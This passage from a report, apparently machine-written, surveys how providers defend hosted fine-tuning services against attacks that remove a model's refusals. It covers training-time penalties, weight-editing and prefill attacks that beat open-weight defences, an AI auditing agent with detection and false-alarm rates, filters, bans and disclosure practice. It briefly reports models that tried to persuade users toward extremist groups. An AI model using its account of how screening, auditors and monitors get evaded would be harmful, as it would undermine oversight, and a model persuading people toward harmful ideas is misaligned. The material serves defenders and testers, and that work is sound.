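The other new method works during training. Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*, started from the way a model chooses its next word. It condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, h, and gives each possible next token t the score h·wₜ, where wₜ is a fixed list of numbers for that token. To begin a refusal, h has to favour words that open one. The team recorded h for eight dangerous prompts in the base model and penalised any change to it during the customer's training:

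L = L_task + λ × average of ‖h_tuned(x′) − h_base(x′)‖²

Here x′ is one of the eight prompts, L_task is the ordinary loss on the customer's data, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. On Llama-3.1-8B, harmful training produced an average attack success rate of 70.7% without the defence and 5.7% with it. The model learned the customers' tasks equally well with or without the defence.

The table covers defences from the two studies. Only figures in the same column are comparable, because Zhang and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the harmless database task, while Lu and colleagues tuned Llama-3.1-8B on data that included harmful examples.

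| Defence | Attack success after harmless training | Task score | Attack success after harmful training | Average task score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15.4% | 99.4 | 70.7% | 78.1 |
| Vaccine | 14.6% | 99.4 | 62.5% | 73.3 |
| Lisa | 12.0% | 94.3 | 52.5% | 73.5 |
| Penalty on opening tokens | 3.3% | 98.5 | 25.1% | 76.0 |
| Repair with one example | 0.0% | 99.4 | Not tested | Not tested |
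| Penalty on changes to h | Not tested | Not tested | 5.7% | 78.2 |

The older defences can look adequate if the test is too short. Lu and colleagues found that several of them let the attack success rate rise above 30% within ten passes through the data, while their own method held up for 50 passes. They also showed why limiting the overall change to the weights fails. In one experiment, the weights' distance from the base model stayed near 0.9 between the 60th and the 600th update, but the attack success rate rose from 8% to 73% because the weights had moved to a harmful setting at about the same distance.

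Both new methods were tested by the teams that invented them, so outsiders should attack them before a provider relies on them. The penalty on h directly controls only the model's state at the end of a prompt, where it picks the first word of its answer, so testers should check whether the model also stays safe later in a conversation. Providers also can't impose the penalty if customers write their own training code, as they do on Tinker, though they could still repair the model afterwards.

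Defences for downloadable weights have to survive much more. In May, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) examined two of them in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. TAR trains a model against simulated tampering, and SEAM is meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities. The researchers attacked the protected models with two techniques that were already well known and required no fine-tuning. They either edited the weights to cancel an internal signal associated with refusing or wrote the start of the model's answer. The table shows the effect of editing the weights on Llama-3.1-8B.

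| Test set | No added defence | SEAM | TAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM gave almost no protection. TAR appears stronger, but the study gives two conflicting figures for it on HarmBench, 33% and 77%, so its resistance on that benchmark is uncertain. These rates count a request as answered if any of 96 edited versions of the model answered it. A single edit chosen at random succeeded on 4% to 5% of requests to the SEAM model. Ten edits chosen with a small trial set reached, on average, 85% of the success rate of all 96, so an attacker would not need to use all 96.

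Kuo and colleagues also found that the defences generally made models worse at following ordinary instructions. Their own countermeasure, which adds this kind of editing to the defensive training, lowered attack success rates by 10% to 20%. These results show that a model can resist fine-tuning and still contain the harmful knowledge. A hosted defence might not fail in the same way, because customers of a hosted service usually can't edit weights.

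OpenAI's and Microsoft's customer guides don't describe any training-stage defence, though Fraser and colleagues suspected that OpenAI used one on GPT-4o mini.

### Testing the tuned model before release

OpenAI's post-training evaluation has 13 categories: two each for hate, self-harm, sexual content and sensitive data, and one each for threatening harassment, violence, illicit acts, propaganda, and advice that breaks OpenAI's policies. Each category has its own pass threshold. A customer whose model is blocked can see which categories it failed and retrain it.

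OpenAI's guide does not give the thresholds or the test questions. Weapons and hacking have no category of their own, so they presumably fall under illicit acts. If most questions in that category concern lesser crimes, a model that helps only with weapons could stay below the threshold. No category covers insecure code or deception, so the evaluation could miss some forms of emergent misalignment.

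Microsoft simulated conversations with the tuned model and looked for the same four kinds of harm as in its data screening. If the model produced too much harmful content, the customer could not deploy it and did not pay for the training. The same thresholds applied to customers with custom content filter settings. A company with permission to use looser filters for violent fiction, for instance, might still be unable to deploy a model tuned to write it.

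The main weakness of a fixed set of questions is that it never triggers behaviour that needs attack-specific elicitation, and stricter thresholds can't fix this. Several of the eight models that Egler and colleagues got past OpenAI's checks needed such elicitation.

Having many categories also creates false alarms. If a harmless model has a 1% chance of failing each of 13 independent categories, it has a 12% chance of failing at least one (1 − 0.99¹³). In the 2025 thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer retrained GPT-4.1 mini on a dataset that had passed before, with the same settings and random seed, and this time the model failed. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent the problem, and that the customer might have to wait a day or two before trying again.

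### An automated auditor

A provider has the training file, the base model and the tuned model, and a better check would use all three. Egler and colleagues built an AI agent that investigates each fine-tuning job this way before deployment. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, with no special training. It could use six tools in any order:

- reading individual training examples
- getting a summary of the whole file, written in pieces by a smaller model
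- putting the same question to the base and tuned models
- running the standard HEx-PHI test
- running HEx-PHI with the system message or prompt changes that the training file suggested
- writing and running computer code

The agent ended each audit with a risk score from 0 to 10. The provider chooses a threshold and treats every job that reaches it as malicious. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless jobs.

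The team tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with eight attacks from earlier research. Two trained the model to adopt a role or routine that overrides refusals, and two taught it to exchange harmful content in disguised form. The other four used insecure code, insecure code behind a hidden trigger, subliminal learning from a misaligned teacher, and a little harmful data hidden in harmless data. For comparison, the team tuned five models on harmless data: two sets of everyday assistant tasks, facts about proteins and disease, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code for teaching.

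The agent audited each of the 13 models 20 times with each combination of tools, over 1,400 audits in total. With all its tools, it caught 56.2% of attacks while wrongly flagging 1% of audits of harmless jobs. The table shows detection rates for several combinations of tools.

| Tools | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
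| Plain HEx-PHI | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training examples | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training examples and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus the file summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| The same, plus adapted HEx-PHI | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The training file was the most useful single source because, after reading a few examples, the agent could often work out the attack, write a matching prompt and get a harmful answer that the base model refused to give. The file summary helped the agent find harmful examples it would probably have missed by sampling. The agent had the most trouble with subliminal learning, where the data gives almost no hint of the trait.

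The differences between rows are partly noise. Adding the ability to run code raised detection from 4.2% to 56.2% at the 1% false-alarm rate, but only from 59.5% to 60.1% at the 5% rate. The benefit of running code shouldn't vary that much between thresholds, so one or two high scores for harmless jobs probably moved the 1% threshold. The headline result is also somewhat optimistic because it is the best of several combinations.

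The false-positive rate is even less certain. One false alarm in 100 independent audits would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. These audits covered only five models, so they weren't independent, and a provider's real customers submit far more varied data.

Some of the false alarms may not have been mistakes. The model tuned on Kashmiri text did sometimes answer harmful requests, and insecure code written for students could help an attacker. The agent also gave high scores to the protein model because it considered the training data false medical information. Egler and colleagues point out that a strong auditor may jailbreak a harmless model, so providers have to decide whether to detect bad intent or weak safeguards. Blocking an honest customer whose data has weakened the model's safeguards may be reasonable, but the provider should explain the problem and offer a repair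 instead of treating the customer as an attacker.

Running several audits per job made the results more reliable. In one experiment, ten agents each audited the job, and an eleventh read their reports and investigated further. When the agents could only read the training examples and question the models, this group caught 49.4% of attacks without a false alarm, compared with 5.6% for a single agent. A single audit with those tools took several minutes and cost about $1. Ten audits and a review would cost somewhat more than $10, a modest addition to the $120 cost of the average fine-tuning job in the study.

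The auditor's performance also depends on which AI model it uses. With the same limited tools and a 1% false-alarm rate, OpenAI's o3 caught 16.6% of attacks and Claude Sonnet 4 caught 20.3%. Qwen 2.5 72B raised few false alarms but wasn't good at drawing out the harmful behaviour. All three models are old as of December 2026, so a current one might do better. Attackers could also design training data to mislead the auditor. Egler and colleagues tried this and failed, but they do not rule out that a more skilled attacker would succeed.

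### How many flags would be right?

Even with a low false-positive rate, most flags can be false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 fine-tuning jobs, of which 50 are malicious. An auditor with the headline results flags 56.2% of the malicious jobs, or about 28, and misses 22. It also flags 1% of the 9,950 benign jobs, or about 100. Only 28 of the 128 flags, about 22%, are correct.

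In general, if a share π of jobs is malicious, and the auditor flags a share d of malicious jobs and a share f of honest ones, the share of flags that are right is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

The next table varies the assumptions. The row with a 5% false-positive rate uses the auditor's measured detection rate at that threshold, 60.1%, and the other rows keep 56.2%.

| Malicious jobs in 10,000 | False-positive rate | Attacks flagged | Honest jobs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
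| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.1% | 28 | 10 | 74% |
| 50 | 1% | 28 | 100 | 22% |
| 50 | 5% | 30 | 498 | 6% |
| 5 | 1% | 3 | 100 | 3% |

Raising the false-positive rate from 1% to 5% catches two more attackers but flags almost 400 more honest customers. Since the study's results don't rule out a true rate near 5%, a provider should measure false alarms on a large sample of its own past jobs before using such an auditor. Measuring a rate of 0.1% with any confidence would take thousands of harmless jobs. The provider also doesn't know how many attackers it has, and the last row depends most on that number.

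A provider that automatically blocks every flagged job would wrongly block about four honest customers for each attacker it stops. If a person reviews the flags first, most honest customers face only a delay. At an illustrative one hour per flag, 128 reviews would take one person about three working weeks, which is manageable for a large company. The reviewer needs to see the evidence behind the flag, because rereading the same innocent-looking file would repeat the weakness of data screening.

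Running the same auditor again on flagged jobs may flag many of the same honest customers, because a job in an unusual language or a medical field may look suspicious every time. If false alarms were random, a repeat audit would clear nearly all the honest customers.

### Filters, monitoring and revocation

Once the tuned model is in use, filters can check each prompt and each answer. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* explains that Gemini's filters block harmful output without changing the model's behaviour. Customers can adjust the thresholds of some filters but not others. A tester should record these settings, since an answer that gets through a relaxed filter may be weak evidence about the default service.

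Output filters complement the earlier checks because they examine the harmful answer itself, even if only the attacker's own kind of prompt produces it. Murphy and colleagues conceded that a simple filter would have stopped the attacks on closed models in *Illusory Safety*. Filters are weaker against disguised answers and against harm that is hard to recognise, such as a subtle security hole in a program. They also block some legitimate answers about medicine, crime or computer security, and every extra check can add delay.

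Providers use monitoring to find patterns across many requests. When it opened GPT-4o to fine-tuning, OpenAI said that it continuously ran automated safety evaluations on tuned models and monitored how customers used them. Repeated evaluations can catch a model that an earlier version of the test missed, but they can still miss one if the questions never include the kind of prompt the attacker uses. Monitoring real use avoids this problem, but it requires the provider to analyse conversations that may be confidential. It can also lead providers to penalise legitimate work, as when OpenAI flagged Fraser and colleagues' account.

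If monitoring finds misuse, the provider can disable the tuned model or close the account. How much this helps depends on how easily the attacker can start again. Suppose an auditor catches 56.2% of malicious jobs and the provider closes the account each time. An attacker with one account and one attempt succeeds 44% of the time. With three accounts, the chance that at least one job gets through is 82% (1 − 0.562³), if the audits are independent. An attacker who keeps opening accounts loses an average of 1.3 before succeeding, and would lose fewer by choosing the type of attack the auditor is least likely to catch. Bans barely slow down an attacker who can easily open new accounts, but losing even one account is a serious setback if each requires a verified company and months of ordinary use.

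## Reporting findings and getting them fixed

A provider can fix a flaw only if it can reproduce the attack and work out which defence failed to stop it. The public mainly needs to know how serious the problem is and whether the provider has dealt with it. A test therefore usually needs two reports, a full one for the provider and a shorter one for the public.

### What a usable report contains

| Subject | Both reports | Provider's report only |
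| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack class | The class in general terms, such as a harmful-data attack or a hidden trigger | The training file or grader, and any trigger |
| Access | Base model, training method, dates and type of account | Account, file and job identifiers |
| Cost | Money, working time and skill | Itemised charges, if the provider disputes the total |
| Attempts | Every job, including those that the provider rejected | Error messages and the order of the attempts |
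| Controls | Results for the base model and a model tuned on harmless data | The control files |
| Scores | Results with margins of error, and the grader used | Test prompts in the attacker's form, with full answers |
| Severity | What harm the answers could enable, and who judged this | Answers that contain hazardous details |
| Failed defence | The stage that failed, such as data screening | How the attack got past it |

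Suppose a tester submits 12 attack jobs at $50 each, and seven produce a usable harmful model. The attack worked in 58% of jobs, but with so few jobs the 95% confidence interval runs from about 32% to 81%. If the provider also charges for failed jobs, each working model cost about $86. Reporting only the seven successes would hide how often the provider's checks worked.

Comparisons between attacks need margins of error too. Murphy and colleagues compared ten combinations of training and prompting and calculated a range of plausible ranks for each. They could say with 95% confidence that one kind of jailbreak-tuning was the most effective method on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. On Claude 3 Haiku they could place it only in the top two, and on Gemini 1.5 Flash in the top three.

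Severity is harder to express as a number. The tester should rate the failure of the checks separately from the harm the answers could enable, and give reasons for both ratings.

Ahmad and colleagues warn that exposing a little-known technique can speed up misuse. A tester should therefore ask the provider for a named contact and a secure channel rather than attach a working attack to an ordinary support request.

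### From private report to publication

The tester first sends the private report to everyone who can fix the flaw, which may mean more than one company. Anthropic developed Claude 3 Haiku, for example, but Amazon runs the service that fine-tunes it.

The provider then tries to reproduce the finding. Training is partly random, so an attack that works in 58% of jobs will fail a single attempt 42% of the time and all three of three independent attempts about 7% of the time. The two sides should agree in advance how many attempts the provider will make before rejecting the report. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty sets a comparable standard by requiring attacks that hijack AI agents to work at least half the time.

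If the attack works, the provider can disable any resulting tuned models while it prepares a lasting fix. The tester should ask what kind of change the provider made, because a new screening rule, a stricter post-training evaluation and a change to the base model each call for a different retest. The tester then repeats the original attack along with the harmless controls.

AI companies have different rules on publishing findings. According to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of nine AI companies by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, Google's AI bounty programme lets researchers decide when to publish, even if Google has not fixed the flaw, but expects advance notice. Researchers need OpenAI's approval to publish any results from testing a model before its release.

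The tester and the provider should agree on a publication date at the start. In ordinary software, the date often depends on a patch, but a tester who waits for a complete fix to a fine-tuning attack may never publish. If there is no complete fix by then, the tester can publish the attack class, the effect and the stage that failed, and keep the method private.

Researchers at FAR.AI, the non-profit that developed jailbreak-tuning, released a public toolkit with attack datasets and evaluation code. Providers can use it to test their own services, and other researchers can reproduce the results, but it also saves attackers work. FAR.AI had earlier offered access to tuned models on request, for research and journalism. Sharing the attack datasets only on request would keep most of the benefit with less risk.

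### Turning an attack into a standing test

A provider can repeat an automated test whenever it changes a model or a filter, at much less cost than hiring experts again. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI builds such tests from red-team results. Staff first decide whether an existing policy covers each example and whether the model's output breaks it. If no policy applies, they consider writing one or changing how the model should behave. The testers' prompts then become the starting set for an automated test, and a classifier evaluates the model's responses.

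Outside testers of the image generator DALL-E 3 found gaps in the handling of misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI used GPT-4 to write many more requests like theirs. A language model rewrites users' requests before DALL-E 3 receives them, and OpenAI used a GPT-4 classifier to check that this model refused or adequately rewrote each forbidden request. After testers noticed that GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice, OpenAI built a safeguard and a test that detects departures from the preset voice.

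These examples concern prompts and outputs, but a standing test of a fine-tuning attack also has to preserve the training data or grader, the settings, the matching test prompts and the result that counts as a failure. Checking the data screening alone costs little, so the provider can do it each time it changes a filter. It should repeat the whole attack, including the training, when it offers a new base model or training method. At $50 per job, ten attack jobs and ten harmless controls would cost $1,000.

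A standing test loses value if engineers adjust the defences to block the specific files it uses. The provider should generate new examples for each round and withhold some from the team that maintains the filters.

### What changed after past reports

An acknowledgement shows that the provider received a report, and a bounty shows that it valued the report, but neither confirms a fix. Confirming a fix requires the provider to say what it changed and a retest to show that the attack now fails while harmless jobs still succeed. If an attack stops working and the provider does not explain why, the cause may be something other than a fix.

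The best-documented disclosure of a fine-tuning attack comes from the software company ServiceNow. *Using harmless data to bypass AI alignment*, by Dvijotham, Kazdan and Puri, describes an attack that uses only harmless training data to make a model answer harmful requests. The attack used 1,000 examples and cost less than $100, and the tuned GPT-4o answered up to 57% of a standard set of harmful requests.

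The researchers told OpenAI about the attack on January 17, 2025, and filed a formal security report on January 23. OpenAI acknowledged the flaw and paid a bounty on February 21, 35 days after first contact. Its fine-tuning team confirmed that it understood the problem and gave permission to publish. The researchers do not mention a fix or a retest. Egler and colleagues got eight published attacks past OpenAI's checks in 2025, which suggests that publication often did not lead to an effective block.

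In December 2023, Pelrine and colleagues at FAR.AI found that OpenAI was blocking a harmful dataset that other researchers had used against GPT-4. FAR.AI's *GPT-4o Guardrails Gone* reported that by October 2024, OpenAI's moderation also stopped the ordinary harmful-data attack on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, although GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 still learned some harmful behaviour. OpenAI did not say which reports, if any, prompted these improvements.

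In February 2025, Murphy and colleagues reported that jailbreak-tuning raised harmfulness scores from at most 6% to above 80% for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In July, they wrote that modern moderation blocked some earlier attacks, but that jailbreak-tuning still worked on the newer GPT-4.1. FAR.AI's newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash was also vulnerable.

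The same newsletter describes two better outcomes, neither involving fine-tuning. While testing GPT-5 for OpenAI, FAR.AI bypassed all the safeguards that act during a conversation, and OpenAI mitigated the flaw before release. This is close to a confirmed fix because FAR.AI found the flaw and reports that OpenAI mitigated that specific flaw, but the newsletter gives no retest results.

In the other case, FAR.AI told OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that their models would try to persuade people of harmful ideas, such as joining extremist groups. Later models made such attempts much less often, with drops of more than 50 percentage points in some cases. FAR.AI credits its disclosure for improvements at OpenAI and Google. That is plausible, but GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 differed from their predecessors in many other ways.

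OpenAI's withdrawal of its fine-tuning service is the biggest change to follow these reports, but the short notice it gave for retiring GPT-4.1 is only weak evidence that they caused it. OpenAI normally promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require faster action. It gave three months for GPT-4.1, but it also gave about three months for some text-to-speech models, and it cited no safety concern in either case.

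### Why a patch can leave the class open

An attack class consists of all the training files that have a certain effect on the model. Data screening looks for features of the files, so a provider can block one file and everything that resembles it but miss others with the same effect. FAR.AI's team thought of jailbreak-tuning one morning and had it working on GPT-4o by the evening. The best version reduced refusals to 3.6%, even though OpenAI had already dealt with the ordinary attack. At ServiceNow, Dvijotham and colleagues tested a defence in which the original model writes the first 15 tokens of every answer. On two open-weight models, it cut the success rate of older harmless-data attacks to between 10% and 17%, close to the level without any attack, but it did little against the team's new attack.

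To find out whether a fix covers the whole attack class, the tester can prepare two sets of attack files before reporting, give one to the provider, and hold back the other for the retest. The figures in this table are invented.

| Files | Jobs that succeeded before the fix | Jobs that succeeded after the fix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack files sent to the provider | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Attack files held back | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
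| Harmless controls | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Here the provider has blocked the files it saw but done almost nothing to stop the rest of the attack class. If none of the held-back jobs had succeeded, the fix would look much better, though the true success rate could still be as high as 26%. The harmless controls show that the provider did not reject every job.

The held-back files should differ from the others in subject, format and writing style, and someone who did not write the first set should prepare them. Otherwise the tester may only be checking whether the filter recognises one person's habits. The tester should also try another base model and, if the service allows it, another training method. The provider should approve the accounts but not tell its monitoring staff which accounts these are. After the retest, the tester should hand over the held-back files too.

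OpenAI will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs on January 6, 2027, which will end such retests on its service. The company sometimes sells dedicated capacity for retired models, which could help a tester re-examine an existing tuned model, but it makes no general promise to do so.

### Bug bounties and disclosure rules

OpenAI's first bounty programme, launched in 2023, excluded model safety problems because they were "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", TechTarget reported. In a 2024 version of its rules, OpenAI promised legal protection for research on such problems and allowed rewards for academic work in very limited cases. ServiceNow's bounty shows that a fine-tuning attack could earn a reward.

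Current programmes still focus on other problems. The table draws on OpenAI's own pages and the Future of Life Institute's comparison.

| Programme | Main target | Top reward | Position of fine-tuning attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Misuse of agents, leaks and account abuse | Not stated in the announcement | Not listed, but possible case by case |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biology | $50,000 | Outside the stated challenge |
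| Anthropic, private programme | Universal jailbreaks on biology, and security flaws | $35,000 | Not listed |
| Google AI programme | Flaws and abuse in Google's AI products | $20,000 | Vertex AI belongs to a separate cloud programme |
| Meta | Privacy and security, including extraction of training data | $30,000 | Not listed |

The biology bounties show how narrow a challenge can be. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered a reward for a single prompt that would make one model, in one product, answer five questions from a clean chat. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned this into a continuing private programme, doubled the reward and added GPT-5.6. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement. Nobody can enter with a fine-tuned model, because OpenAI's customers can't fine-tune GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6.

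The best way to report a fine-tuning attack to OpenAI is probably through the Safety Bug Bounty's case-by-case clause. A report that a particular check failed can meet the requirement for a specific fix more easily than a report that fine-tuning weakens refusals in general.

Companies also lack a common way to share these findings. Security researchers record software flaws in a public catalogue under CVE numbers, so that users of the affected software can look them up. OpenAI's policy for assigning these numbers excludes jailbreaks, policy bypasses and other flaws in model behaviour, and directs researchers to other channels. Even under the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed, a researcher who found a flaw common to several companies would have to report it to each one under different rules. A shared scheme for such flaws would need one contact point and a single publication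 date, so that one company's announcement does not expose the others.

### Outside ratings and the EU Code

The Future of Life Institute's index has 37 indicators, including "Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning", which distinguishes hosted fine-tuning from the release of weights. The July 2026 edition notes that safety mitigations are in place for hosted fine-tuning of Claude 3 Haiku and several Gemini models, citing Amazon's and Google's own pages, but does not report how well the mitigations work. Jailbreak-tuning had worked on both companies' services in 2025.

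The Future of Life Institute also assumes that supervised fine-tuning on a company's platform preserves the core safeguards, but it often fails to preserve the refusals trained into a model. The entry for Claude 3 Haiku is unchanged from the winter 2025 edition. Reviewers grade whole groups of indicators, so fine-tuning gets no separate grade, and a provider that improved its checks might see no change in its score. The indicator would be more useful if it recorded whether outsiders had attacked the service, how often they succeeded and whether a retest confirmed any fix.

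Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. According to the Institute's summary, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. They are exempt if the model is comparably safe to one already assessed, or if they can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. Signatories must give evaluators enough time, computing power and information, and suitable access, which can include the model version with the fewest safeguards. The Code also mentions bug bounties as one way to monitor a model after release.

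These provisions would help with a worst-case test. The summary does not mention fine-tuning services, so a company could apparently satisfy the requirement without letting anyone test its data screening. Signatories also must not store or analyse evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission. That protects confidential test questions, but a fine-tuning service has to analyse the training file to screen it. An evaluator would need to permit the normal automatic checks but forbid the company to study the test files for other purposes.

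Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from January 1, 2028. The developer may not make payment depend on the result, and must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit. The auditor checks whether the developer has met its obligations under its safety framework, so the audit will probably cover fine-tuning only if the framework does.

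## What an external test cannot show

If a tester gets a harmful tuned model past a provider's checks and can repeat the result, the service has a weakness. If the attack fails, the tester learns only that it failed on that day and from that account. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) describes the same asymmetry throughout computer security. Observation can show that a system is insecure but not that it is secure, because security is a claim about everything that might still happen. Herley used a six-character password at a large online shop for fifteen years without a break-in, but that doesn't show that the password was safe.

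A tester can refute the claim "no customer can remove this model's refusals" but can never confirm it. The tester can confirm a narrower claim, such as "data screening rejects all 200 of these openly harmful files", by submitting the files. Herley notes that one can observe whether a system meets goals like this, but an attacker may still do something the goals don't cover. A test plan should therefore state the exact claim before the first job, and the report should not replace it with a broader one.

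The asymmetry also means that a successful attack can justify a new check, but a failed attack never shows that an existing check is unnecessary. Herley warns that defences therefore pile up, with no good way to rank them or drop the useless ones. On a fine-tuning service, the accumulated checks reject some honest customers' jobs. Testers can at least record how many harmless jobs each check stops.

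### What zero harmful answers can rule out

Suppose a tuned model gives no harmful answers to the 330 prompts in HEx-PHI. If its true rate of harmful answers is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³³⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. For n prompts, it is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is roughly 3/n when n is large. With 330 prompts, the bound is 0.9%. A model that answers one harmful request in 110 could therefore still get a perfect result, and someone who sent it 1,000 such requests would receive about nine harmful answers.

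The formula treats the prompts as independent, but a model that refuses one request for malware will probably refuse the next. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a standard correction, which divides the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of prompts in a group and ρ is the correlation between answers within it. HEx-PHI has 30 prompts per category. With a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.9, so 330 prompts are worth about 85 independent ones and the bound rises to about 3.5%. Kaur cautions that this is an approximation and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly.

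Both bounds apply only to prompts like those tested. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that having a language model reword harmful requests, while keeping their meaning, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Kaur also compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another much more than they resembled the queries. This may not matter for attacks, since attackers don't write like ordinary users, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attackers' prompts to compare the test prompts with.

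Testers can reduce the problem by rewording each request several ways and reporting each result. Scale is harder to address because a popular service handles far more requests than any test can include. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes measuring how the highest probabilities of a harmful answer grow as the test set gets larger, then extrapolating, for example from 1,000 queries to 100,000. But the forecast depends on later queries resembling the earlier ones.

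### Why twenty failed attacks are weaker evidence

For 20 failed attacks, the same formula gives an upper bound of 14%. Lowering this bound soon becomes expensive, as the table shows for jobs that cost $50 each.

| 95% upper bound on the attacks that get through | Failed attacks needed, with no successes | Training cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14% | 20 | $1,000 |
| 5% | 59 | $2,950 |
| 1% | 299 | $14,950 |
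| 0.1% | 2,995 | $149,750 |

But these bounds hold only if the tester draws attacks at random from all possible attacks, and nobody has a list of those. Testers tend to try published attacks, which the provider can also read about, while attackers try whatever they expect to work. Suppose 1% of possible attack files get through, and all of them use an idea the tester hasn't had. All 20 of the tester's attacks will fail, but an attacker who has the idea will succeed on the first attempt, and the 14% bound doesn't measure that risk.

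Twenty fine-tuning jobs may count as fewer than 20 trials. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, adapting each one to the last result, has run one trial. The same applies to a tester who revises the training file after every rejection. A second trial would require someone else to start without knowing what the first person tried.

A failed campaign can still be strong evidence of safety if the same campaign usually succeeds against weak services. In one of Kaur's illustrative examples, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. A failure is then nine times as likely if the system is safe (90% against 10%). If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of safe systems, a failure is only 1.5 times as likely (15% against 10%), which makes it very weak evidence.

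A tester can estimate the first of these rates with a positive control, a system known to have the weakness. For example, the tester could use the same files to tune an open-weight model with no data screening. If the attack doesn't work there either, its failure on the closed service isn't evidence that the provider's checks work. The second rate is harder to estimate because doing so requires a system known to be safe.

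A tester can also get a valid bound for a narrower group of attacks. For example, the tester could generate 1,000 files of one attack class by a fixed procedure and submit 59 chosen at random. If the provider blocks all 59, probably fewer than about 5% of the files in that pool would get through, though someone else's files might get through much more often.

*Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor et al., 2025), a study with co-authors from the UK AI Security Institute, gives another reason not to generalise from a filter's record on individual examples. It found that judging training and inference samples one at a time is fundamentally limited as a defence against fine-tuning attacks. Providers therefore also need checks that consider a whole fine-tuning job, but Egler and colleagues' auditing agent, which does this, caught only 56% of attacks at a 1%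 false-alarm rate.

### Unexplained blocks and changing checks

Testers often can't see why a job failed. The customer in *Fine-tuning blocked* gave OpenAI the numbers of two rejected jobs and asked why they were rejected, but the thread contains no explanation from the company. Microsoft names the categories of harm it detected, but not the examples that caused the failure.

A fine-tuned model can fail to deploy for reasons unrelated to safety. In the forum thread *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error*, several OpenAI customers report that they finished training a model and then received an error because the safety evaluation itself had not run properly. A tester who counted every undeployable model as a blocked attack would mistake these software faults for successful defenses.

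Harmless control jobs, submitted at the same time as the attacks, reveal many of these faults. The best remedy is a log from the provider showing which check stopped each job. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists safety-filter responses among the things a company could show outside testers. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), however, outsiders can often only send prompts and read answers, and even that is at the developer's discretion. A provider worried that the log would teach testers to evade its checks could release it after the last job.

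Checks can also change without notice. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer's dataset failed OpenAI's safety tests after once passing them, and OpenAI said only that it had rolled out an update. It posted the same message in the thread about evaluation errors, where a customer asked for a release note and was told there was no further information to share. Another customer later reported that the error was still occurring.

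No one outside the service could tell whether the first customer's model had failed because of a stricter test, a fault or ordinary noise between training runs. The same uncertainty affects red-team results. A report that a service blocks an attack, or that the attack works, may be wrong a week later.

Every result should carry a date, because a provider's checks can change. A tester can also resubmit one known attack and one harmless file each month, which would cost $1,200 a year at $50 per job. If both start to fail, the provider has probably tightened its checks generally or broken something. If only the attack's result changes, and a repeat confirms it, the defence against that attack has probably changed. Providers could make such changes much easier to detect by publishing a version number for their checks, without revealing how the checks work.

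### Older models and limited resources

Published results for closed services cover models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, not the strongest models of late 2026. Newer models might or might not keep their refusals better. Murphy and colleagues found several cases in which the newer model was easier to corrupt. A more capable model could also do more harm after losing the same refusals.

OpenAI's customers can't fine-tune its newest models, so the old results matter most when a provider is deciding whether to let customers fine-tune a stronger model. The provider should repeat the known attacks before allowing it. In the meantime, outsiders can try the attacks on recent open-weight models. These tests show how newer models respond to harmful training, but not how a closed service's checks would respond to the attacks.

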